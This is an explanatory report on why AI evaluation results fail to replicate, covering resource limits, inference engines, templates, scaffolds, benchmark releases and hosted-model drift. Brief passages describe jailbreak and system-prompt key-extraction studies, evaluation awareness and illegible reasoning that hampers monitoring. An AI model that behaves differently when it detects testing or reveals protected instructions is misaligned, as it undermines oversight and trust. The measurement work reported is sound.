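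In the experiment that followed, reported in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic changed only the resource limits. It ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no ceiling, and kept the Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks the same.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
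| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | no reliable change (p = 0.40) |
| No ceiling | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the resources made no difference. Up to 3x, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. The score hardly moved because, according to Anthropic, most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. From 3x to no ceiling, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Above 3x, the extra resources helped the agent solve tasks by letting it install large software packages or run test suites that need a lot of memory.

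One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some language models start by installing the standard Python packages for data science, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's built-in library, which needs little memory. The memory limit therefore affects which approach succeeds, so scores with a strict limit and scores with no limit measure somewhat different abilities.

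The score rose 6 points in total, and almost 4 of those came from 3x upward, so it may still have risen about 2 points up to 3x. Anthropic couldn't distinguish a rise of that size from chance, but gaps between the top models on such leaderboards are often just as small. The experiment also seems to have scaled processors and memory together, which makes it a bundled change. Anthropic's examples suggest that memory accounted for most of the rise.

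A second experiment varied only memory. On 227 software issues from SWE-bench, with ten samples each, the score was 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline memory than at the baseline. Anthropic expected a smaller effect than in the main experiment because these tasks need fewer resources. It also repeated the main experiment on other Claude models and found an effect in the same direction, though its size varied. It hasn't tested other companies' models rigorously.

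Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guaranteed resources and the ceiling separately, and set the ceiling just high enough that scores at the two amounts differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that ceiling was about three times the recommended amount. Anthropic also advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations match.

Terminal-Bench used this method for version 4.0. Its maintainers ran the tasks with ample headroom and then chose processor, memory and time settings that didn't affect the final results. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely or never reach. The remaining errors are mostly refusals and responses that exceed the output limit. The maintainers also removed eight tasks and fixed 19, so nobody can attribute a difference between a model's scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 to the resources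 alone. A change to resources, tasks or prompts raises the first digit of the version number and requires everyone to rerun the benchmark. A change to the grading raises the second digit, and teams can regrade their existing runs.

### Equal limits or sufficient limits

When a team compares two models, it can give both the same limits, or it can give each enough that the limits don't hold it back. Equal limits keep one more factor constant, but models differ a lot in how much they write, so a limit that is generous for one can be tight for another. On their Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard runs, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Sonnet 5 sometimes hit the time and output limits, and Terminal-Bench had not enabled a setting that would have allowed it longer responses.

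Cutting every model's token budget by the same proportion doesn't make the test equal either. *Broken Chains* (2026) tested models from four companies on AIME problems with a fraction of the tokens they needed. With 10% of the tokens, OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models solved none of the problems, while xAI's Grok still solved 83%. Google's Gemini scored 17% when truncation interrupted its reasoning and 67% when it did not reason at all, so interrupted reasoning can be worse than none. A ranking under a tight limit may mostly reflect how well each model handles interruption.

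METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tries to set limits high enough that they don't restrict the agent. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes in half of its attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it runs each task six times up to a token and time limit, then checks whether the model had enough tokens. When METR published results for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, a reader pointed out that those models had a limit of 16 million tokens, compared with 2 million for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked whether some of the improvement came from the larger budget. A METR researcher replied that the 2 million limit had not been a bottleneck, because the agents' performance levelled off quite early, but that the choice might be out of date.

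The reply is reasonable, but settling the question for Claude 3.7 would need a run at 16 million tokens. METR later ran this kind of check on Claude Opus 4.5. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that a researcher, worried that the model's results had not clearly levelled off, repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, four times the earlier limit. The preliminary time horizon barely changed. In the joint exercise of government institutes, a larger token limit also made no significant difference for either model on the hacking tasks.

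Two models can have different limits without creating a confound if raising the limit between those two values doesn't change either model's score on the tasks in question. For some resources, scores may never level off. In Anthropic's experiment, the score was still rising when the memory limit was removed altogether, so no amount of memory was obviously sufficient, and a team has to choose an amount and publish it.

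Equal limits are the right choice for claims about efficiency, such as which model solves more tasks for the same money. For claims about capability, especially dangerous capabilities, it is better to set limits high enough for the model to show what it can do. A limit that is too tight makes the model look less capable than it is, and an attacker can buy more tokens. A replicating team should start with the original limits, even if they look too low. It can then double the token budget in a separate run and check whether the score changes by more than the noise floor.

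## Inference software, evaluation frameworks and their versions

A replicating team can copy the original temperature, token cap and memory limit and still test the model under different conditions, because the software that runs and scores the model has its own settings. At least six layers of this software can change the prompt, the choice of tokens or the scoring without anyone intending it.

| Layer | What it can change | Example |
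|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | Prompt, choice of tokens | A default penalty on repeated words |
| Chat template | Prompt | Turn markers that one team adds and another omits |
| Numerical precision | Token probabilities | Weights in 16 bits for one team and 4 for another |
| Evaluation framework | Prompt, scoring | Instructions for the grader that ship with the framework |
| Scaffold | What an agent sees and can do | Earlier reasoning that the scaffold deletes |
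| Benchmark release | Items, tests, limits | A corrected test that accepts more solutions |

Precision is the easiest layer to check because a team can see it in the file's format. A team that downloads a model by name may get weights that someone has already compressed to 4 bits each. Kaplan's results for 4-bit and 3-bit storage differed, so a team needs to record the exact format.

### Five engines running the same weights

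Two engines that load the same weights and receive the same prompt should produce the same text, apart from small rounding differences. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, tested this by changing only the engine. They compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with a reference, Hugging Face's transformers, a general-purpose library for running models. They kept the following constant:

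- Weights and precision. Every engine ran the same five models in FP16, a 16-bit number format.
- Prompt. The researchers took each model's chat template from its own files and applied it themselves, so that no engine would apply a different one.
- Decoding. All runs used greedy decoding, with a cap of 2,048 output tokens for standard models and 32,768 for reasoning models.
- Batch size. Each engine processed one request at a time, which removes the batching effects that Thinking Machines Lab described.
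- Hardware and versions. Everything ran on one Nvidia H100 GPU in one software container, with a fixed version of each engine.

They ran each configuration with twelve seeds on four benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

| Model | transformers | llama.cpp | SGLang | vLLM | LMDeploy | Ollama | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.83 | 90.45 | 90.45 | 90.47 | 90.45 | 90.75 | 0.38 |
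| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.23 | 84.15 | 84.23 | 83.85 | 84.53 | 74.30 | 10.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 91.74 | 91.74 | 91.74 | 91.72 | 91.79 | 91.81 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B | 78.47 | 78.24 | 78.24 | 78.32 | 73.54 | 61.87 | 16.60 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 94.39 | 94.24 | 94.31 | 94.16 | 94.01 | 94.01 | 0.38 |

The DeepSeek model's score varied by 16.6 points across engines. Under the reference, it differs by only 13.3 points from Qwen3 30B, which has about four times as many weights. But without Ollama and LMDeploy, the DeepSeek scores lie within 0.23 points of each other, and the three Qwen3 models scored almost the same on every engine. The spread between the best and worst of six scores therefore overstates the change a team should expect from swapping one engine for another, unless one of the two engines is an outlier.

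The average scores also understate the disagreement. Ollama's 16.6-point deficit is about 219 questions, but its final answer differed from the reference on more than 360. On GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions worth half a point each, the spread ranged from 3.5 to 8.6 points across the five models.

Most configurations gave the same score in all twelve runs, as expected for greedy decoding on single requests. The main exception was vLLM, whose GPQA score for Qwen3 Thinking 30B had a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

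Pape and colleagues then changed the controls one by one for the Llama and DeepSeek models. On a different type of GPU, the DeepSeek spread was 17.2 points. At temperature 0.7, it was nearly the same as under greedy decoding. With four requests per batch, which excluded llama.cpp and Ollama, the remaining engines still differed by 4.6 points, almost entirely because of LMDeploy. The differences between engines therefore do not depend on one GPU, one temperature or one batch size.

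On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the DeepSeek model's rate of harmful responses varied by 8.9 points with the inference engine and was 51.8% under vLLM. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks under every engine. A developer that tested one version of the DeepSeek model in one engine and the next version in another could therefore mistake a difference of up to nine points caused by the engine for an improvement from safety training.

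### Where the engine gap came from

The experiment shows that the engine caused the gap, but an engine combines multiple factors. Pape and colleagues switched off individual features to find out which ones mattered.

One cause was an extra start token. Many models expect this special token at the beginning of the text, and the researchers' prompts already included it where a model's template called for it. Ollama added another, even in the mode that should pass a prompt through unchanged, and LMDeploy did so for the DeepSeek model only. As a result, the prompt changed in two of the engines, though the researchers had meant to keep it constant. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template doesn't use a start token.

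The other large cause was a repetition penalty of 1.1, which Ollama applies by default. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, usually by dividing positive scores by the penalty. Suppose the next digit in a calculation should be 7, with a score of 10.0, and the second-highest score is 9.5, for 8. If a 7 has already appeared and an 8 hasn't, the penalty reduces the score for 7 to 9.1, and the engine picks 8. Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this, because the engine applies the penalty before it selects the highest-scoring token. Mathematical working often repeats numbers, so the penalty can cause many errors there.

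Prefix caching and tie-breaking had smaller and less predictable effects. With prefix caching, an engine stores its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. This splits up the arithmetic and changes the rounding. Tie-breaking matters when two tokens have exactly the same score, which can happen in a 16-bit format. The reference always picks the token with the lower ID, while LMDeploy's parallel threads pick one arbitrarily.

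The researchers measured these effects on GSM8K and GPQA. In each row below that lists a changed setting, only that setting differs from Ollama's defaults.

| Configuration | DeepSeek, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | DeepSeek, GPQA | Llama, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama with its defaults | 61.87 | 74.30 | 27.27 | 22.22 |
| Extra start token removed | 69.22 | 82.64 | 29.29 | 26.77 |
| Repetition penalty off | 73.54 | 75.97 | 28.79 | 24.24 |
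| Prefix caching off | 61.41 | 73.24 | 30.81 | 23.23 |
| transformers (reference) | 78.47 | 84.23 | 33.33 | 24.75 |

For Llama on GSM8K, the two effects add up to almost exactly the gap to the reference. Removing the start token gained 8.34 points and turning off the penalty gained 1.67, a total of 10.01 against a gap of 9.93. For the DeepSeek model, the gains are 7.35 and 11.67, a total of 19.02 against a gap of 16.60. If the two effects were independent, Ollama with both corrections would score 80.89, above the reference. The effects more likely overlap, because some problems are answered correctly after either correction alone. In that case, the interaction is negative, at roughly 2.4 points.

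Pape and colleagues report no run with both corrections, so it is unclear how the corrections interact and how much of the gap they explain together. They say turning off the penalty effectively closed the most extreme gaps, but the DeepSeek model still scored 4.9 points below the reference after that change.

On GPQA the two defaults explain less. For the DeepSeek model, the gains from correcting each one separately add up to 3.54 points of a 6.06-point gap, and turning off prefix caching also gained 3.54 on its own. For Llama, removing the start token alone took the score above the reference. Each of these shifts is only a few questions, so they are weak evidence about any one cause. The same correction can have different effects on GSM8K and GPQA. Removing LMDeploy's extra start token raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score from 73.54 to 78.24, which closed nearly the whole gap, but left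 its GPQA score unchanged. Changing LMDeploy's tie-breaking to match the reference moved the same model's score by 0.06 points on GSM8K and by −3.54 on GPQA.

None of these separate tests used JailbreakBench, so the mathematics results can't show whether the 8.9-point difference in harmful responses came from the start token, the penalty, rounding or something else. The obvious next experiment would be to repeat the single changes on JailbreakBench.

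Running everything in transformers, the reference library, would avoid most of the problem, but it is slow. Qwen3 30B produced about 12 tokens a second in transformers and 137 in SGLang. No engine gave the best scores in every case. Transformers had the best average rank over the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, but vLLM ranked first when the researchers excluded either GSM8K or Qwen3 Thinking 30B. A team that tried several engines and reported the best result could therefore inflate its score, so Pape and colleagues advise choosing the engine before the evaluation.

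A replication should use the original engine and version where it can. If nobody recorded the engine, it is safer to rerun all the compared models in the same engine. Pape and colleagues tested one version of each engine, so their results don't show how much two releases of the same engine differ, though any release can change a default. Many engines report how many tokens they read in a prompt, and the team can catch extra tokens by comparing that number with its own count.

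### Chat templates and tool calls

Pape and colleagues applied the chat templates themselves because engines and evaluation code handle them differently. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) gave six models the same 200 mathematics questions with and without their templates, keeping the prompt content the same. All six scored lower with the template, usually by a wide margin.

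 Developers train chat models to expect their templates, so a team could easily assume the opposite and never check.

The researchers then left the template out of their own set-up. The earlier study whose baselines they were reproducing had used a template for three of its four models. For those three, any gap between the two studies' results includes the effect of the template along with everything else that differed.

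Templates can also change a safety measurement. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) measured how well models distinguish test prompts from ordinary use, and tried three templates on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Hugging Face's default template gave a substantially higher peak score than the other two. The study suggests that the model's developers had optimised the default, so the other templates made the model seem less aware of being tested.

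An agent acts by writing a tool call, a short structured message that names a program and its inputs. The software also has to recognise these calls. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (2026) points out that the scaffold, the engine and the template can each accept, rewrite or reject a tool call, whatever the model's ability. vLLM refuses requests that offer the model tools unless the team starts it with two extra options. SGLang accepts the same requests, but returns the tool call as ordinary text unless the team has named a parser, the code that converts the text into a call.

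A scaffold that expects structured calls would then record the agent as describing actions but never taking any. Like an agent that runs out of tokens, it would fail a capability test but look harmless in a safety test. A harm rate of exactly zero is therefore a reason to check that the same agent can complete a harmless task in the same set-up.

### Scoring code and default graders

The evaluation framework runs on top of the engine and determines which answers are scored as correct. Its defaults can interact with other changes. METR moved its measurements from its own framework, Vivaria, to Inspect before comparing scaffolds in early 2026. When METR read the transcripts of tasks on which the new scaffolds did much worse than its usual ones, it found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained newlines or spaces. Changing the scaffold had altered the format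 of these answers, and the resulting lower scores looked like a loss of ability.

METR rescored those runs. It looked only at tasks where the new scaffolds had done badly, so the corrections could only raise their scores. This slightly strengthens its finding that the new scaffolds were no better.

Rewriting a benchmark for a new framework creates more opportunities for such errors. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, checked 34 tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection of tasks from 29 benchmarks, many of them converted to a shared format. Two bugs in shared grading code affected 13 of the 34. One grader ran the agent's program twice, and another mishandled special characters. Several other tasks rejected their correct reference solutions because the software called an extra grading service under the wrong condition.

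Running the reference solution catches the last kind of error, and a team can do it before spending money on a model. It won't catch a grader that is too lenient or too strict about responses that differ from the reference. When a model grades a safety test, the framework's default grading instructions also affect the results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve versions of the grader's prompt.

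### The same model in different scaffolds

Many researchers call an agent's scaffold a harness. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) notes that studies comparing agents built on different models can't show whether the scaffold or the model caused a difference in behaviour. Several studies have kept the model constant and changed the scaffold, with very different results.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. They kept the instructions, tests and 15-minute time limit the same, and the system prompts nearly the same. Each model attempted each task once in each scaffold.

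| Scaffold | Qwen, tasks solved | MiniMax, tasks solved | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |

The scaffolds' pass rates differed by 2 points for Qwen and 8 for MiniMax. With 50 tasks, the 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so chance could explain most or all of it. The paper's breakdown of failures lists slightly fewer solved tasks than these percentages imply (17 for Goose with MiniMax, though 38% of 50 is 19), perhaps because some successful runs that ended in an error are counted in another category.

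Vats and Golev stress the roughly 40-fold gap in tokens between Goose and OpenCode. Some of that gap probably comes from a difference in counting. Goose's total for Qwen averages about 750 tokens per turn, against about 26,000 for OpenCode. A scaffold normally resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, which would take more than 750 tokens, so Goose's total probably leaves out much of the resent text. Vats and Golev list token accounting among the likely reasons for the gap, but also call the ratio robust because it rests on totals. Comparing the hosting service's bills would show how much of the gap comes from counting.

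The scaffolds also had different turn limits. Goose and OpenHands-SDK stopped after 40 turns, while OpenCode had no limit, and between 12% and 29% of its runs went past 40. The researchers treat the turn limit as part of the scaffold, which is reasonable for someone choosing a product, but someone who wants to know why two scaffolds get different results would have to set the same limit for each. The researchers also left temperature and the other sampling settings at the hosting service's defaults.

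METR's comparison found even smaller differences. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, METR's simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. It also ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold that proposes several actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one. METR then recalculated the time horizons on many randomly redrawn sets of tasks. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%, so neither difference is statistically significant.

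Many people had expected the companies' own scaffolds to do better, since the companies had optimised them for their models. METR suggests that those scaffolds suit interactive work, where a person checks in. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user. METR did not set an equivalence margin, so the result doesn't show that the scaffolds are interchangeable. METR's earlier, preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, which would be an interaction between model and scaffold.

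On Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues found much larger gaps. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard scaffold, and GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher. When they allowed 32 times as long for each task, the first gap closed and the second shrank to 5 points, so Terminus-2 was mostly slower rather than less capable. More than half of failed runs had timed out, with the share ranging from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code.

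The time limit may explain why METR saw no such gap, because METR gives its agents large budgets. It can't be the full explanation, since Vats and Golev found small gaps under a 15-minute limit. The models and scaffolds differed between studies, and nobody has run all of them under the same limits. A replicating team may find that a scaffold's effect measured under one time limit disappears under another.

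### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games with no instructions, in which an agent has to work out the rules by playing. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, published scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation to fit in the space available. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort.

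| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline figures, 62.7% for the Standard harness and 99.9% for the Provider Adapter harness, are the best score in each harness, but they come from different reasoning efforts. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. The difference in effort barely affects this comparison because the Provider Adapter scores are all close to 100%. The effect of the harness still ranged from 36 to 81 points depending on the effort. Reasoning effort might seem very important to Astra in the Standard harness, but it makes almost no difference in the Provider Adapter harness, partly because the scores there have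 little room to rise.

The most widely repeated comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and that TNW had itself repeated the comparison without saying so. Astra's best score in the Standard harness was 62.7%, 55 points above Sol's. The remaining 37 points came with the change of harness and effort.

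OpenAI had already shown in July that the harness affected Sol's score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's own version. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and compacted the conversation instead of deleting messages.

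OpenAI retained reasoning and added compaction, but gives a score only for the two changes combined. Its version also measured the limit in tokens instead of characters. OpenAI says the two limits are similar because most of the text is game grids. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter also combines retained reasoning and compaction. Running the official harness with only retained reasoning, and again with only compaction, would show what each contributes.

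OpenAI recommends evaluating its models with the settings it uses in its products. ARC Prize argues that comparing companies requires a shared interface, and that a future general AI should be able to work with it. OpenAI and ARC Prize are answering different questions, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. A test for dangerous capabilities should include the developer's own features, because anyone who misuses the model through the developer's products will have them. A replication of a published score has to use the original harness, even if it looks unfair to the model.

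### A new release of the benchmark

Benchmark maintainers also fix mistakes, and a fix changes the test. Terminal-Bench 2.0 contains 89 tasks that reviewers had checked before its release. Buchanan and colleagues audited it using reports from users, records of earlier runs and AI agents that looked for faults, with people deciding on the repairs. They found defects in 28 tasks and released the corrected set as Terminal-Bench 2.1. The defects fell into three kinds, and some tasks had more than one:

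- In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. One test required a database file to remain identical down to the last byte, which the instructions hadn't mentioned.
- Twelve tasks had drifted, because they relied on software packages, websites or online services that had changed since the release.
- Eight tasks had an unsuitable environment, such as too little memory for even the correct solution to run reliably.

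The researchers then ran 19 combinations of model and scaffold on both releases. Scores rose by as much as 12 points. The order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order, though some agents moved by up to three places. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had an unusually large gain and climbed three places. The two weakest agents, which had scored below 40%, lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard ones that weak agents rarely solve.

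A few tasks account for most of the rise. The pass rate on one task, which asks for a single file that works as both C and Python, went from 5% to 80% after a repair to the tests alone. Four other tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%. If the 61 unrepaired tasks stayed the same, the repairs add about 4 points to the average agent's score, and more than three-quarters of that comes from these five tasks. Some repairs made a task harder to pass. The pass rate on a document-formatting task fell from 53% to 37% after a repair to its environment, which had let the tests accept wrong answers.

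Someone who compares a new model's score on 2.1 with an old model's score on 2.0 could mistake several points gained from repairs in the new release for progress in the model. Agents rank in nearly the same order on both releases, so a broad claim about which agents are strongest holds on either one. A claim about the size of an improvement, or about two agents a few points apart, may depend on which release was used.

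Because the release changed many things at once, we can't always tell which kind of repair mattered. The cause is clear for the C and Python task because only its tests changed. For another task, training an image classifier, the maintainers changed the instructions, environment, tests, time limit, memory and number of processors. Its pass rate rose from 5% to 69%, but we can't tell from these results which repair was responsible.

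Two groups can also repair the same defect differently. Before Terminal-Bench 2.1 came out, the Chinese AI company Z.ai published its own corrected set, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified. When instructions and tests conflicted, Z.ai edited the instructions to match the tests. Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because telling the agent what the tests check can give away part of the answer. Z.ai also adapted the task environments to Claude Code, and reported that this alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. A score on "the corrected Terminal-Bench" could therefore come from either version.

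Using the same version number doesn't guarantee the same test either. The twelve drifted tasks changed while the benchmark was still called 2.0, because they depended on things outside it. Two teams that ran version 2.0 several months apart could have faced different tasks without either of them changing a file. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbering every release, publishing a fingerprint of each task's files and keeping a public record of changes. A fingerprint reveals any edit to the files but not a change to a website the task depends on, so a replicating team should also run the reference solutions on the day of its evaluation and compare any failures with the original team's.

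## Hosted models and graders that change over time

A team that runs open weights on its own machines can keep a copy of the model, but this isn't possible with an API, a service that takes prompts and returns text from a company's servers. Between the original evaluation and the replication, the company may update the model, compress its weights, change a default setting or withdraw the model. The date is therefore a variable in every evaluation of a hosted model, and a replicating team can't hold it constant.

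### What a version name fixes

Companies usually offer a hosted model under two names. "gpt-4o" is an alias that OpenAI can point at a newer version, while "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" is a dated version that should stay the same. Many researchers report only the alias. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Fifty-three gave too little detail to identify the model, and another nine had this problem in part of their work. None of the papers discussed the problem.

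Evertz and colleagues then tested how much the version matters. They put a secret key in each model's system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 kinds of attack. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts, and the January 2024 version revealed it in 16.1%. Someone who knew only the name "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could wrongly conclude that the attacks had improved. Two versions of GPT-4 revealed the key in 9.6% and 8.1% of attempts, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

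Recording the exact version helps only while the company still offers it. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its API, lists shutdown dates for eight of the ten versions in that experiment. Three of those dates had passed by early October 2026, and the other five are 23 October. After that, nobody will be able to repeat most of the experiment, just as METR has been unable to rerun withdrawn models. Newer models may be withdrawn too. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives an April 2026 launch date for that model and rules out retirement only until April 2027. OpenAI's page lists no dated versions of the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models.

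Even a dated name may not identify a fixed model. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) warns that commercial models can change behind their version identifiers. It cites a check of 85 software engineering papers, 18 of which used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five of the 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Model changes are only one possible cause, since incomplete code or ordinary run-to-run variation could also explain the failures.

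OpenAI's API can return a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the set-up that produced a response. According to *The deterministic seed your provider treated as a hint not a contract* (2026), OpenAI promises in its documentation that outputs "will mostly be identical" if the fingerprint, seed and request settings all match. A different fingerprint shows that something changed on OpenAI's side, but not what changed or whether it affected the score. The team also can't use an old fingerprint to request the old set-up. Fingerprints are therefore useful mainly as a warning during a long experiment. If the fingerprint changes between the baseline run and the changed run, the team should repeat the baseline.

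### Settings that services change or refuse

A replicating team can send the same request as the original team and have the service treat it differently because a default setting has changed. In 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, the company lowered its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models. Top-p determines which unlikely tokens can be sampled. If a refusal token has a probability of 99.5% and a compliance token 0.5%, the compliance token can be sampled at 0.999 but not at 0.99, so the model complies about once in 200 attempts under the old default and never under the new one. Two teams that left top-p unset, one before the change and one after, would get different results on the kind of rare behaviour that safety evaluations look for.

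Services between the team and the model have their own defaults. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored the reasoning effort setting in requests to Claude 4.6 and newer models. It now passes the setting on to Anthropic, so a script that sets the effort to high may have run at the default effort in May and at high effort in July.

Some newer models no longer accept certain settings. GPT-5 mini rejects a temperature of 0.2 and supports only the default of 1, according to an error message a user posted in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*. Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, advises customers to send a temperature to GPT-5.1 and later models only when reasoning is off. An unofficial reference, *OpenAI Chat Completions*, also lists the seed among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models reject. OpenAI's own page says only that support for settings varies by model.

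Anthropic has tightened its limits on sampling settings in stages. In its guide to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tells users not to set both temperature and top-p. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, any value other than the default returns an error, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a program that provides a single interface to many companies' models.

A team that gets an error at least knows it can't copy the original setting. OpenRouter instead ignores the temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 and, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, for Claude Sonnet 5. A team could request temperature 0, get no error, and publish a result "at temperature 0" that the model produced at some other setting. To check, the team can send an open-ended prompt 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at the default. If the answers vary as much in the first set as in the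 second, the setting probably has no effect.

### Routing services

An open-weights model can still change if the team reaches it through someone else's servers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) treats a hosted open model as a separate service at each provider, each of which changes over time. A routing service such as OpenRouter also chooses which hosting company answers each request. The hosts may store the weights at different precisions, and price is a poor guide to which host is closest to the published weights. A July 2026 LessWrong post about OpenRouter found that the cheapest and most expensive hosts of Llama 3.3 70B both used 8 bits, while a host priced in between used 16, the precision Meta published.

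Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had eight open models classify sentences from British election manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence at temperature 0, through OpenRouter and 33 hosting companies. They also ran five model configurations on their own hardware, for about a million classifications in total. The labels were perfectly reproducible on their own hardware. Through OpenRouter, the share of sentences that got the same label all 100 times ranged from 26% to 92%, depending on the model.

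One odd label in 100 is enough to make a sentence count as unstable, so the 26% can arise even when labels rarely change. If every label had an independent 1.3% chance of differing from the usual one, only about 27% of sentences would get 100 identical labels. The result shows that exact reproduction fails, but not that most labels are unreliable.

The study found that for five of the eight models, most of the variance arose within single hosting companies, so a team replicating a result on one of those models would remove less than half of the variance by using a single host. A likely reason is that batch sizes vary on shared servers, which Thinking Machines Lab identified as a source of different answers at temperature 0. This variation may have a larger effect on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a rounding difference can change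 which sub-networks process a token.

The choice of host can still determine a study's outcome. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that DeepSeek's R1 and two other models often mixed random words and nonsense into their reasoning. This is a safety concern because developers hope to catch bad intentions by reading that reasoning. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, suspected that a badly configured host was the cause. The replication used Jose's code, the same 100 difficult science questions and the same grader model, GPT-4o, but switched the host from Targon to Novita.

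| | Targon (original) | Novita (replication) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Both hosts appeared to use 8-bit weights, so recording the precision would not have explained the gap. Any change in the grader, GPT-4o, during the roughly six months between runs can't account for much of the gap either, because nostalgebraist read the new transcripts and found none of the gibberish that was common in the old ones. The higher accuracy of the newer results also suggests that Targon's set-up was faulty.

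Jose agreed that the host had contaminated the R1 results, and said that running capability tests on several hosts first would have been better than relying on OpenRouter's labels. The replication was possible because Jose's saved files recorded which host had answered each request. The configuration named two hosts, but Targon answered every request. By April 2026 neither host offered R1 through OpenRouter, and DeepSeek had removed it from its own API, so nobody could rerun the original condition or compare it with an official version.

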